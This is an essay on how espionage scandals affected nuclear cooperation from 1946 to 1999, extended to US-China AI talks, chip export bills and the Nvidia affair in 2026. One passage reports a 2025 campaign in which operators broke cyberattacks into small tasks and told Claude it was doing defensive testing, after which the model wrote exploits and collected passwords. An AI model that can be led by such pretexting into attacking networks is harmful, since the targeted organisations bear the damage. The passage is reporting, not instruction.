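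Secrecy also hindered the talks. In 1947 Robert Oppenheimer and the physicist Robert Bacher, one of the atomic energy commissioners, thought no one could describe what an international agency would do without discussing classified subjects. The American delegates were told to steer the drafting toward unclassified subjects. The United States was asking other governments to let an agency run their atomic plants, but was limiting what it would tell them about how such plants worked.

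### Whether Stalin would have agreed

Oppenheimer had helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but by early 1947 he wanted to break off the talks. He told Frederick Osborn, the new American delegate, that the Soviet government would never open its territory and that no plan could make other countries safe while one stayed closed. If he was right, neither the Act nor the spy case destroyed a real chance of agreement with Moscow.

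Good evidence supports his view. On 20 August 1945, two weeks before Gouzenko left the embassy, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, the longtime head of his secret police, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that only people who had "lost their sense of reality" could believe in the controls the majority wanted. George Kennan, by then the State Department's head of policy planning, pointed out that delay helped the Russians, who could keep talking while they built their own bomb. Moscow also needed American disclosures less than the report assumed, because its spies had already supplied much of the information.

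The counterargument is that the Americans never gave Stalin a fair test. Their plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control of its mines and plants while the United States still had the only bombs. Other delegates told Osborn that Baruch had used steamroller tactics and had given them no chance to help write the plan or to negotiate with the Russians themselves. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an agency that would have access to national plants but still be subject to the veto. An Australian delegate, R. L. Harry, said these proposals might have looked "useful and hopeful" a year earlier.

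American officials were not sure they wanted the negotiations to succeed, either. In September 1947 John Sullivan of the Navy Department did not see how the Senate could ratify a treaty based on the plan. James Forrestal, soon to be Secretary of Defense, asked what the United States would do if the Russians suddenly accepted. George Marshall, the Secretary of State, answered that further negotiations would reveal what the Russians really meant.

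These are good reasons to doubt that the Baruch Plan was a serious offer, at least by 1947, but they don't show that Stalin would have accepted a better one. Any workable plan needed inspectors whom the Soviet government could not block, and even Gromyko's June proposals kept the veto. I think Stalin would probably, though not certainly, have refused every such plan, because the decree of August 1945 makes it hard to imagine him giving up a bomb of his own. The talks formally reached an impasse in May 1948.

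### Secrets that had already gone

On 20 December 1946, less than two weeks before the civilian Commission took over, the US Army codebreaker Meredith Gardner read part of a Soviet intelligence cable, sent two years earlier, that listed scientists working on the Manhattan Project. The decrypts, later code-named Venona, were among the first signs that Soviet intelligence had been much closer to the bomb project than Gouzenko's papers indicated. They could not have influenced the Act, which was already law, and the Army kept them secret.

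The leaks had happened during the war, under the Army's own strict rules, and no statute could have recovered that information. The new rules could at best stop further losses, and they did that poorly where a spy already had the trust of an allied government. In November 1947 the United States, Britain and Canada met in Washington to agree on what they could declassify. The British delegation included Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, who met Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, at a cocktail party after one session. A month later Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was also a Soviet agent, helped to draft the principles of the modus vivendi.

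## When other spy cases ended cooperation and when they did not

The Gouzenko case became public while the Senate was writing the Atomic Energy Act, so we cannot tell from this case alone whether spy scandals usually damage cooperation or whether this one did so because of its timing. Four later cases provide a comparison. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in 1950 halted talks on a joint atomic programme with Britain and Canada, and the Cox Report of 1999 ended exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. But the arrests of Gennadi Zakharov and Nicholas Daniloff in 1986 did not prevent a missile treaty, and the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994 did not stop Americans from helping Russia guard its nuclear material.

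### Klaus Fuchs and the talks of 1949–50

The United States needed a new agreement with Britain and Canada because their 1948 uranium arrangement was due to expire at the end of 1949. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (17 May 1949) urged the Secretary of State to act in good time, consult leaders in Congress and find out whether a deal would need formal congressional approval.

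Truman presented the plan to leading members of Congress on 14 July. Vandenberg thought it meant bailing out the British again. Hickenlooper thought it broke the Atomic Energy Act, and McMahon also doubted it was legal. When the full Joint Committee on Atomic Energy met on 20 July, its members asked so many hostile questions that Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, never got to read out the proposals. Truman still believed he could make the agreement on his own authority, but a week later Acheson told the committee that the President would not press the point.

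The talks opened on 20 September, just as American officials were establishing that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Attlee told the House of Commons that the first round had made "good progress" (Hansard, 1949). But according to Hewlett and Duncan, two senior State Department officials told Lilienthal on 29 September that the talks were going badly. Britain wanted its own complete atomic programme, while the Americans wanted as much of the work as possible done in North America, far from any Soviet attack.

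In December the two sides came much closer. The Americans offered a complete exchange of information and places for British and Canadian scientists in every part of their programme. In return, Britain would limit itself to two reactors and exchange the plutonium for American weapons. The British accepted most of this on 29 December, but also wanted a small plant for enriching uranium and the freedom to expand later. The five atomic energy commissioners disliked the reply. On 18 January, two State Department officials thought the main remaining dispute was whether Britain could build more plants.

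On 2 February 1950 Lewis Strauss told his fellow commissioners that Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Britain's Harwell laboratory, had confessed to spying. Fuchs had worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235, and then on the bomb at Los Alamos. He had sent Moscow detailed written figures on gaseous diffusion. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted in 1951 that it had since become the only production method in use at Oak Ridge. The American offer of December 1949 would have opened the same subjects to British scientists, and a man in Fuchs's post would have been an obvious candidate to send.

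Congress reacted more calmly than it had in July. McMahon told a meeting of the Joint Committee that "we are in a hell of a mess", but its members did not blame the British or the Commission. Senator Eugene Millikin told reporters that they would have to check whether the country had "any secrets left". According to Papers Past's *Official U.S. Discussions*, a press report of 6 February, some congressmen expected more opposition to sharing weapon secrets with Britain and Canada.

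American security had also failed. The Under Secretary of Defense told Acheson that when Fuchs visited in 1947, the Commission had admitted him to conferences on the basis of letters he brought, without going through the regular security channels or telling the FBI. Acheson recorded this in a note of 3 February, now at the Truman Library.

Historians disagree about how much cooperation the Fuchs case destroyed. Acheson wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* quotes him and concludes that Fuchs ended "any small prospect of a joint program". It also says that Fuchs's confession terminated the modus vivendi of 1948, but this is wrong. Arneson wrote later that the modus vivendi had governed relations ever since and that exchange in its nine areas was continuing. He blamed the Act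 for the limits on that exchange and did not mention Fuchs. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, agrees that the talks stopped but the fundamentals of atomic cooperation survived.

Fuchs's confession was the immediate cause of the breakdown, but Hewlett and Duncan call the chances of close cooperation "problematical" even without it. The commissioners had already criticised the British terms, and Congress would have had to agree. The breakdown also depended on the case becoming public. The Commission had heard on 2 November 1949 about an FBI letter saying the British were investigating atomic espionage, but the second round of talks still began as planned on 28 November.

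In April the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. "Atom Envoy" to Revive Talks with Britain* (1950) repeated a New York newspaper's story that the diplomat Philip Jessup would reopen the negotiations, but the State Department said he needed his new atomic clearance as Acheson's adviser. New scandals followed when Bruno Pontecorvo disappeared to the Soviet Union that autumn and Donald Maclean defected in 1951. Full exchange did not come until 1958.

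### Zakharov, Daniloff and the Reykjavik summit

On 23 August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist employed by the United Nations in New York, as he bought documents about a jet engine. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, the Moscow correspondent of *U.S. News & World Report*, after an acquaintance handed him a package. The KGB said the package contained military secrets, and the US government said the KGB had framed Daniloff to get Zakharov back.

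A second meeting between President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev was at stake. They had agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to visit each other's countries, but had not fixed dates, and relations had been poor since. *Free Daniloff, Reagan Tells Shevardnadze*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Moscow had already cancelled a May meeting of foreign ministers in protest at the American bombing of Libya. In a memorandum held at the Reagan Library, White House staff warned that the President needed room for manoeuvre at home to hold a summit at all, and that recriminations over Daniloff could put it at risk.

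Then, on 17 September, the United States ordered 25 members of the Soviet mission to the United Nations to leave. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York the same day. In *Meeting with Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze*, a briefing for the President, national security adviser Poindexter (1986) noted that Reagan had decided against an ordinary meeting but might summon Shevardnadze to tell him how strongly Reagan felt about Daniloff.

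On 19 September, Shevardnadze delivered Gorbachev's invitation to a short meeting in Iceland or London, perhaps for a single day, to push arms control forward. Reagan chose Iceland but insisted that Daniloff come home first. He wrote in his diary that he "enjoyed being angry," according to a footnote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day.

George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, and Shevardnadze then bargained over the prisoners and the summit together. Shultz proposed that the two governments describe the releases as unrelated events, though they would agree on them privately in advance. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of a later meeting, he offered dates in October for Iceland if the Soviet side accepted the whole set:

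- The Soviet Union frees Daniloff without trial.
- The United States frees Zakharov 24 hours later.
- The Soviet Union releases the physicist and dissident Yuri Orlov along with four or five other people.
- The 25 Soviet employees get one or two more weeks to leave.

Shevardnadze refused to release anyone besides Orlov. He had instructions to delay Orlov's release by a month, but he offered to persuade Moscow to shorten the delay to ten or fifteen days. He also warned that if his government responded to the expulsions and Washington retaliated again, there could be no summit.

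Daniloff left Moscow on 29 September. The next day Zakharov pleaded no contest to all three charges and went home, and Shultz announced that Orlov would be free to leave by 7 October (State Department's *Editorial Note*). Thomas Simons, an American official who helped prepare the summit, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the two sides had agreed on it "in the outcome of the Daniloff-Zakharov Affair". Shultz remembered having little more than a week between the announcement and the flight to Iceland.

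In Time's *It Could Be Useful*, Shultz denied that the governments had traded Zakharov for Daniloff. He could point to Orlov's release as an additional American gain. But he had told Shevardnadze that everything was one package, so the releases of Zakharov and Daniloff clearly depended on each other.

The affair probably did not cause the summit. In *Reykjavik*, Blanton and Savranskaya treat Gorbachev's invitation as an attempt to create momentum after a year of controversies, of which the affair was only one. But the affair forced the two foreign ministers to negotiate almost continuously for ten days and gave both leaders a reason to settle quickly.

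Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and parted without an agreement because they could not settle their dispute over American missile defences. The expulsions that Shevardnadze had feared came afterwards. Moscow expelled five American diplomats, Washington expelled 55 Soviet ones, and Moscow then withdrew about 260 Soviet employees from the American embassy. Even so, the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union* credits the Reykjavik meeting with propelling the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The two leaders signed a treaty on those missiles in Washington in December 1987. The biggest step towards it had nothing to do with spies and came that February, when Gorbachev stopped making the treaty conditional on limits to missile defence.

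### Aldrich Ames and Russia's nuclear material

As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Congress feared that weapons or weapons material would go astray. In late November it passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle them. By early 1994 the United States was paying for work in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

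The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, on 21 February 1994. Since 1985 he had sold Moscow the names of the CIA's most important Soviet sources, and the Soviet authorities had executed at least ten of them. His spying did far more harm to people than Nunn May's had. He had also continued spying after the Cold War ended, while Russia was accepting American aid.

Some members of Congress called for a freeze on that aid. President Bill Clinton refused, arguing that dismantling Russian weapons made Americans safer. Each government expelled one of the other's intelligence officers. That summer, American weapons laboratories signed their first contracts with Russian nuclear institutes to improve how weapons material was guarded and accounted for. In October, Congress loosened the law on Restricted Data so that the President could share some of it with another country to help control such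 material. Talks with Russia on using this power stalled the next year.

Fear of smuggling also helped keep the programme going. In August 1994 German police seized more than 300 grams of plutonium at Munich airport, and stopping the aid would have done nothing to prevent the next theft. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and most of the remaining work ended after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but nobody has seriously blamed Ames for the programme's end.

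### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In the mid-1990s Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories began technical exchanges with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to guard nuclear material and how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1998 they demonstrated safeguards equipment together in Beijing. The exchanges were small and were not meant to cover weapon design.

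The House of Representatives had meanwhile set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to study technology transfers to China. In its public report of 25 May 1999, the committee claimed that China had stolen design information on seven American nuclear warheads, and it treated scientific visits as opportunities for Chinese intelligence. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several Presidents, and other scholars at Stanford University answered in December that parts of the report were inflammatory and poorly supported. American intelligence agencies had concluded in April that spying had probably helped China's programme, but they could not separate its contribution from that of published material, contact with foreign scientists and China's own work.

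Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, became the best-known suspect in the scandal. The Energy Department dismissed him on 8 March 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen warhead secrets. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, most of them under the Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail, most of it in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count, and the judge apologised to him from the bench.

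The laboratory exchanges ended in 1999, and in October Congress used the annual defence law to restrict visitors from sensitive countries. But on 7 May American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, and China had suspended military contacts and arms control talks with the United States in protest. The exchanges might therefore have stopped for a time anyway, though the bombing does not explain the new American restrictions.

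Nuclear security work later resumed through China's civilian atomic agency, and the two countries held another joint demonstration in Beijing in 2005. The exchanges with the Chinese weapons laboratory did not resume in their earlier form. Trade, which mattered far more to both governments, continued, and Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, one year after the Cox Report.

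### The results compared

| Case | Cooperation at stake | What became public | What followed | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouzenko, 1946 | Open atomic science, exchange with Britain and Canada, international control | Soviet spy network and Nunn May's reports | A stricter Act; the United Nations talks continued until 1948 | Soviet conduct, existing support for secrecy, disputes with Britain |
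| Fuchs, 1950 | Joint atomic programme with Britain and Canada | Theft of bomb and uranium separation secrets | Talks stopped; the limited exchange of 1948 continued | Doubts in Congress, dispute over British plants |
| Zakharov and Daniloff, 1986 | Summit and missile negotiations | Two arrests and 25 expulsions | Summit in October 1986, treaty in December 1987 | Gorbachev's wish for arms control |
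| Ames, 1994 | American help in securing Russian nuclear material | Betrayal of CIA sources | Help continued and grew | Fear of nuclear smuggling |
| Cox Report and Lee, 1999 | Exchanges between weapons laboratories | Alleged theft of warhead designs | Exchanges ended; civilian work later resumed | Bombing of the Chinese embassy |

### Which conditions separate the cases

Cooperation suffered most when the spies had taken the kind of information that the governments planned to share. Fuchs is the clearest example, because the December offer covered bombs and uranium separation. Nunn May's reactor information was also close to what Britain wanted from the United States in 1946. The 1999 case fits less closely, because the exchanges concerned safeguards and the alleged theft concerned warheads, but both involved the same laboratories. Zakharov's case involved a jet engine and Ames's a list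 of agents, neither of which was connected with the missiles or the plutonium under discussion.

Agreements that relied on verification were also less exposed to spy cases. The 1987 treaty let each country inspect the other's missile sites, so an American senator could vote for it even if he believed that the Soviet Union spied constantly. Ames's spying did not make it harder to check whether a Russian storage site had a new fence. The joint programme of 1950, by contrast, would have depended on British security clearances, and Fuchs had held one for years. But verification does not guarantee success. The American plan of 1946 for international control included extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected it for reasons that had little to do with Gouzenko.

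The 1946 case was unusually damaging because a bill was pending in Congress, but a pending bill does not reliably distinguish the spy cases that ended cooperation from those that did not. Congress had no bill on the joint programme before it in February 1950, although American negotiators had told the British that a binding agreement depended on Congress. A pending bill gives opponents of cooperation a chance to act, but they still need the votes. In 1994 Congress had to vote on more money for Russia within months of Ames's arrest, and it approved the money.

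A leader's commitment did the most to preserve cooperation when he could act on it alone. In October 1949 Truman wanted the partnership with Britain so much that he talked of appealing to the public for support, but he had already promised Congress a say. Reagan could accept Gorbachev's invitation without a vote. Clinton defended aid to Russia in 1994 and trade with China in 1999, and both survived. The laboratory exchanges with China were too small to get much of a President's attention.

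Somebody gained from publicity in almost every case, so this condition explains little by itself. Groves used the Canadian spy case to argue against open science. Strauss, who had opposed the exchange with Britain in 1948, told the Commission about Fuchs, though he tried to keep the news among the commissioners. Clinton's opponents could use both Ames and the Cox Report against him, but only the campaign over the Cox Report ended any cooperation.

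Mutual need may matter more than any of these conditions. Britain and the United States went on dividing uranium after Fuchs confessed because both programmes needed it. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted fewer missiles, and Americans feared what thieves might do with Russian plutonium. The American laboratories would have lost little if their Chinese exchanges had stopped, so the exchanges had few powerful defenders.

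### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to test six explanations, especially when the explanations overlap. In 1946 and 1950 the stolen information resembled what Britain wanted, but Congress also had a say in both years, so we cannot tell which fact did more damage to cooperation. The outcomes also differ greatly in size, since losing a programme of laboratory visits matters far less than losing a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

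This comparison cannot show how often spy cases end cooperation, because all five cases are famous and all involve decisions by the United States. A scandal that officials settled quietly would be harder to find and would probably have done less harm.

The case of Jonathan Pollard could also break the pattern above. Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, had sold Israel large numbers of secret documents, and the FBI arrested him in November 1985. The two governments continued to cooperate, and in 1987 the United States named Israel a major non-NATO ally. Under the pattern, their cooperation should have suffered badly, because intelligence was what they shared.

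## Whether AI espionage cases could close off cooperation between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials began talks on the risks of artificial intelligence in September 2026. Less than two months later, a spy scandal led Jensen Huang to resign as head of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the world's leading AI models. As in 1946, the news broke while Congress was working on a bill that opponents of openness could use.

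### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first round took place during trade talks, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one. Chinese reports describe this as the first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

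At the summit that followed, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), says both leaders accepted that term. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still calls them the China–US artificial intelligence dialogue.

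The two sides describe similar aims. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, called for more detail in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Those questions were still open in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

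The next round was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave the date as 27 November and said both governments had confirmed it. It is not clear whether the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). So far, the cooperation consists of talks, a warning channel without published rules, and spoken promises. A spy case could not destroy much, but it could stop the two governments from turning any of this into a working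 arrangement.

### Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets

The best-proven case of AI espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From 2022 he copied confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure equal to the best abroad.

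The Justice Department charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A later indictment raised the total to 14, seven for theft and seven for economic espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count.

The files covered Google's AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that links thousands of chips into one system for training models. Ding's theft was comparable to taking information about an atomic plant in 1946, rather than about the bomb itself. On the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that anyone in Beijing had asked for the files. Alan Nunn May, by contrast, handed his report to an officer of Soviet military intelligence.

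The law Ding broke also differs greatly from the rule that makes atomic information secret from the moment it exists. Information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it, and Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not. If Google had published the designs, prosecutors could not have used this law to charge an engineer who sent them to China.

### Distillation and model weights

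American laboratories also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in a memorandum to the House committee on China in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

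Nobody has tested these figures in court, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. If Anthropic's numbers are right, those companies used its models heavily and in breach of its terms, but the numbers don't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from that use. DeepSeek, the company that has worried Washington most, accounted for only about one per cent of the exchanges. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, so the dispute is over whose outputs they may use, not the technique itself.

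Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would be far more serious because the thief could run the model without its owner's safeguards. No case of a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading American model has been publicly confirmed. Such a theft might stay secret, as Klaus Fuchs's spying did for years, so the lack of a public case is only modest evidence that none has happened.

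### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a different kind of spying, in which AI was the tool. It said a group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The operators broke each attack into small tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

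Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check the attribution. The Chinese government usually responds to such accusations by saying that it opposes and punishes hacking. Anthropic could see what the attackers did inside its own system, so its account of their methods deserves more confidence than its identification of their sponsor.

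This campaign strengthens the argument for an incident channel, since both governments would want to know quickly about an AI system attacking their networks. But Beijing and Washington would both be very unlikely to report operations by their own intelligence services.

### The scandal at Nvidia

In early November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom American security officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The two are not related. She had been chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. The American government suspects Megaspeed of helping China get chips that export rules barred it from buying.

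Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Trump helped to arrange his return. On 1 December members of Congress questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China. He maintained that the company had obeyed the law and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy.

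The evidence that she was a spy is still secret or second-hand. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal* repeats a report of a classified memorandum saying that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to target him. It also quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying investigators had reached no conclusion about who she was. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless" and "a smear", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think company or national secrets had been compromised.

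Canadian judges could check Gouzenko's documents, but the public has no comparable evidence in this case. Even if the accusation is true, the harm may come from smuggled goods and influence over a powerful executive rather than from stolen science.

### What Congress did

Lawmakers reacted within days. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four bills that they pressed their colleagues to pass, and Republicans wanted to attach new restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. By 4 December the leaders of both houses and the relevant committees had cleared three of the four for inclusion:

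| Bill | Main effect | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and lets Congress stop export licences | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then extends American controls to their companies | Cleared for the defence bill |
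| Remote Access Security Act | Helps the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips abroad | Not cleared separately, but the AI Overwatch Act has provisions with the same aim |

Neither house had yet voted on the final defence bill.

Some members cited espionage directly. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Democrats React to Nvidia Shock as They Prepare for Power*, report that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked what Trump had known about Huang's relationship with a suspected intelligence asset. Others used the scandal to return to an older complaint. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that chip exports had already been "a big issue around here". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, did not mention spies when she summed them up as keeping chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and tagging every chip that leaves the country.

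The scandal seems to have changed the bills' chances of passing much more than their contents. Eastland reports that the bills had been in preparation for months and that negotiators made few changes. One change softened the Match Act by letting foreign companies service restricted machines in China with Washington's permission. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Nvidia lost much of its influence in November, when its chief executive became the subject of the inquiry.

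This mechanism differs from the one in 1946, when the Senate's committee rewrote an open bill in the weeks after the arrests. This time, Republican leaders also had another reason to hurry, because Democrats had just won both houses in the midterm elections and Republicans had only until January to pass restrictions on their own terms. The scandal probably explains most of the sudden shift, since Johnson and others spoke up within days of it, but the election may explain why they chose this bill.

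On 16 November the Trump administration's Commerce Department also restricted shipments of advanced chips to data centres in third countries, where Chinese firms had been renting computing power. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States.

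It may matter more to Chinese AI companies than the ban on direct sales. Nvidia had already stopped selling its H200, the best chip the rules allowed it to ship to China, and Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few of them. The 18-month ban on Blackwell chips also fits Trump's plans, since he has suggested selling them to China in two or three years, once they are out of date.

None of the four bills would stop scientists from publishing or talking to Chinese colleagues. In January 2025, days after a DeepSeek model alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill that would have barred Americans from AI research with Chinese institutions, but lawmakers did not promote it after the Nvidia scandal.

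Government research ties had already narrowed. When the two countries renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out AI and other emerging technologies. This limit resembles the one in the declaration of November 1945.

### Why the talks survived November

The spy scandal did not stop the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said the allegations never came up between Trump and Xi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders made more promises about AI than they had in September, though the promises were vague.

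Earlier spy cases suggest some reasons the talks could survive the spying allegations. Trump can hold talks without a vote in Congress, much as Reagan could go to Reykjavik after the Daniloff affair. The alleged spying concerned chips, while the talks concern testing methods and warnings, so the talks would not give China what it was accused of taking. Neither government has to trust the other much, because the talks so far commit them to almost nothing.

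A more ambitious agreement would lose that last advantage. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is hard to check from outside, and a limit on training powerful models would need inspectors or some way of monitoring data centres. Inspectors would see much of what a spy wants to see. Testing methods can also be sensitive, since a good test of whether a model can attack computer networks gives some guidance on how to build one that can.

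The dispute over chips could also disrupt the AI dialogue, because Bessent and He lead both the AI talks and the trade talks. UDN reports that officials were preparing the November round through trade channels. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the rule of 16 November, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses over chips, the AI dialogue could stop even if neither government decides to end it.

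Bessent sees no contradiction between the two policies. He complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict Megaspeed, and his department helped direct the new chip rule while he was preparing for talks with China. Xi has apparently accepted this for now. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, records both his call for cooperation on AI safety and his ministries' opposition to the rule.

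Congress could still end the talks. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who was worried about Chinese spying, added a clause to a spending law that barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China without special approval. Congress has renewed the restriction ever since. It could pass a similar clause to cover the AI dialogue without new evidence of theft. The November bills contain no such clause, but the new Democratic majority will be able to subpoena witnesses about the Nvidia affair from January.

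### How AI secrets differ from atomic secrets

Unlike the atomic programme of 1946, AI is mostly in private hands. Companies develop the leading models, and their researchers move between employers and publish some of their work. Before the government could make most of this work secret, it would have to take control of it from people who have never worked for the state.

China also has much less to gain from stealing than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Chinese companies already release some of the world's strongest open models, whose weights anyone can download. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If that gap held, a stolen model would lose most of its value within a year or so, though gaining a few months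 might still matter to a government that thought it was in a race.

The small gap between American and Chinese AI weakens the case for cutting off scientific exchange, because American researchers would lose access to useful Chinese work. In 1946, by contrast, almost nothing useful was coming back from Moscow. The small gap could also make American politicians more anxious, because a single theft might close it.

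Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. A few companies make them, customs officers can count them, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. That may be why Congress has targeted chips rather than research. The Act of 1946 controlled both information and material, but published papers and foreign laboratories would almost immediately make a modern law controlling AI information hard to enforce.

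Even the chip advantage may not last. Huang's main argument against the restrictions is that they give his Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market to improve in. Trump has made a similar point. If they are right, the controls will speed up the loss of the one near-monopoly the United States still has. Bessent's estimate suggests that losing it would take years.

### Whether security should come first

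Many people who worry about AI want the laboratories to protect themselves before governments negotiate anything. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, described 38 ways to steal a model and set out five levels of protection. According to the report, the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, was not yet achievable and would need help from government security agencies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in *Situational Awareness* that weak security would give China the most important discoveries and leave the United States no time to be careful.

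Good security could also help an agreement. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to release models able to run large cyberattacks. The agreement would achieve little if a criminal group or a third country could copy such a model's weights from an American server. Each government would have to know that its own companies controlled their models before it could vouch for those companies.

The opposing worry is that security measures meant to protect files will come to restrict people too. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and resist turning everything into a security matter. His government gains from looser controls, so the argument needs evidence beyond his statement.

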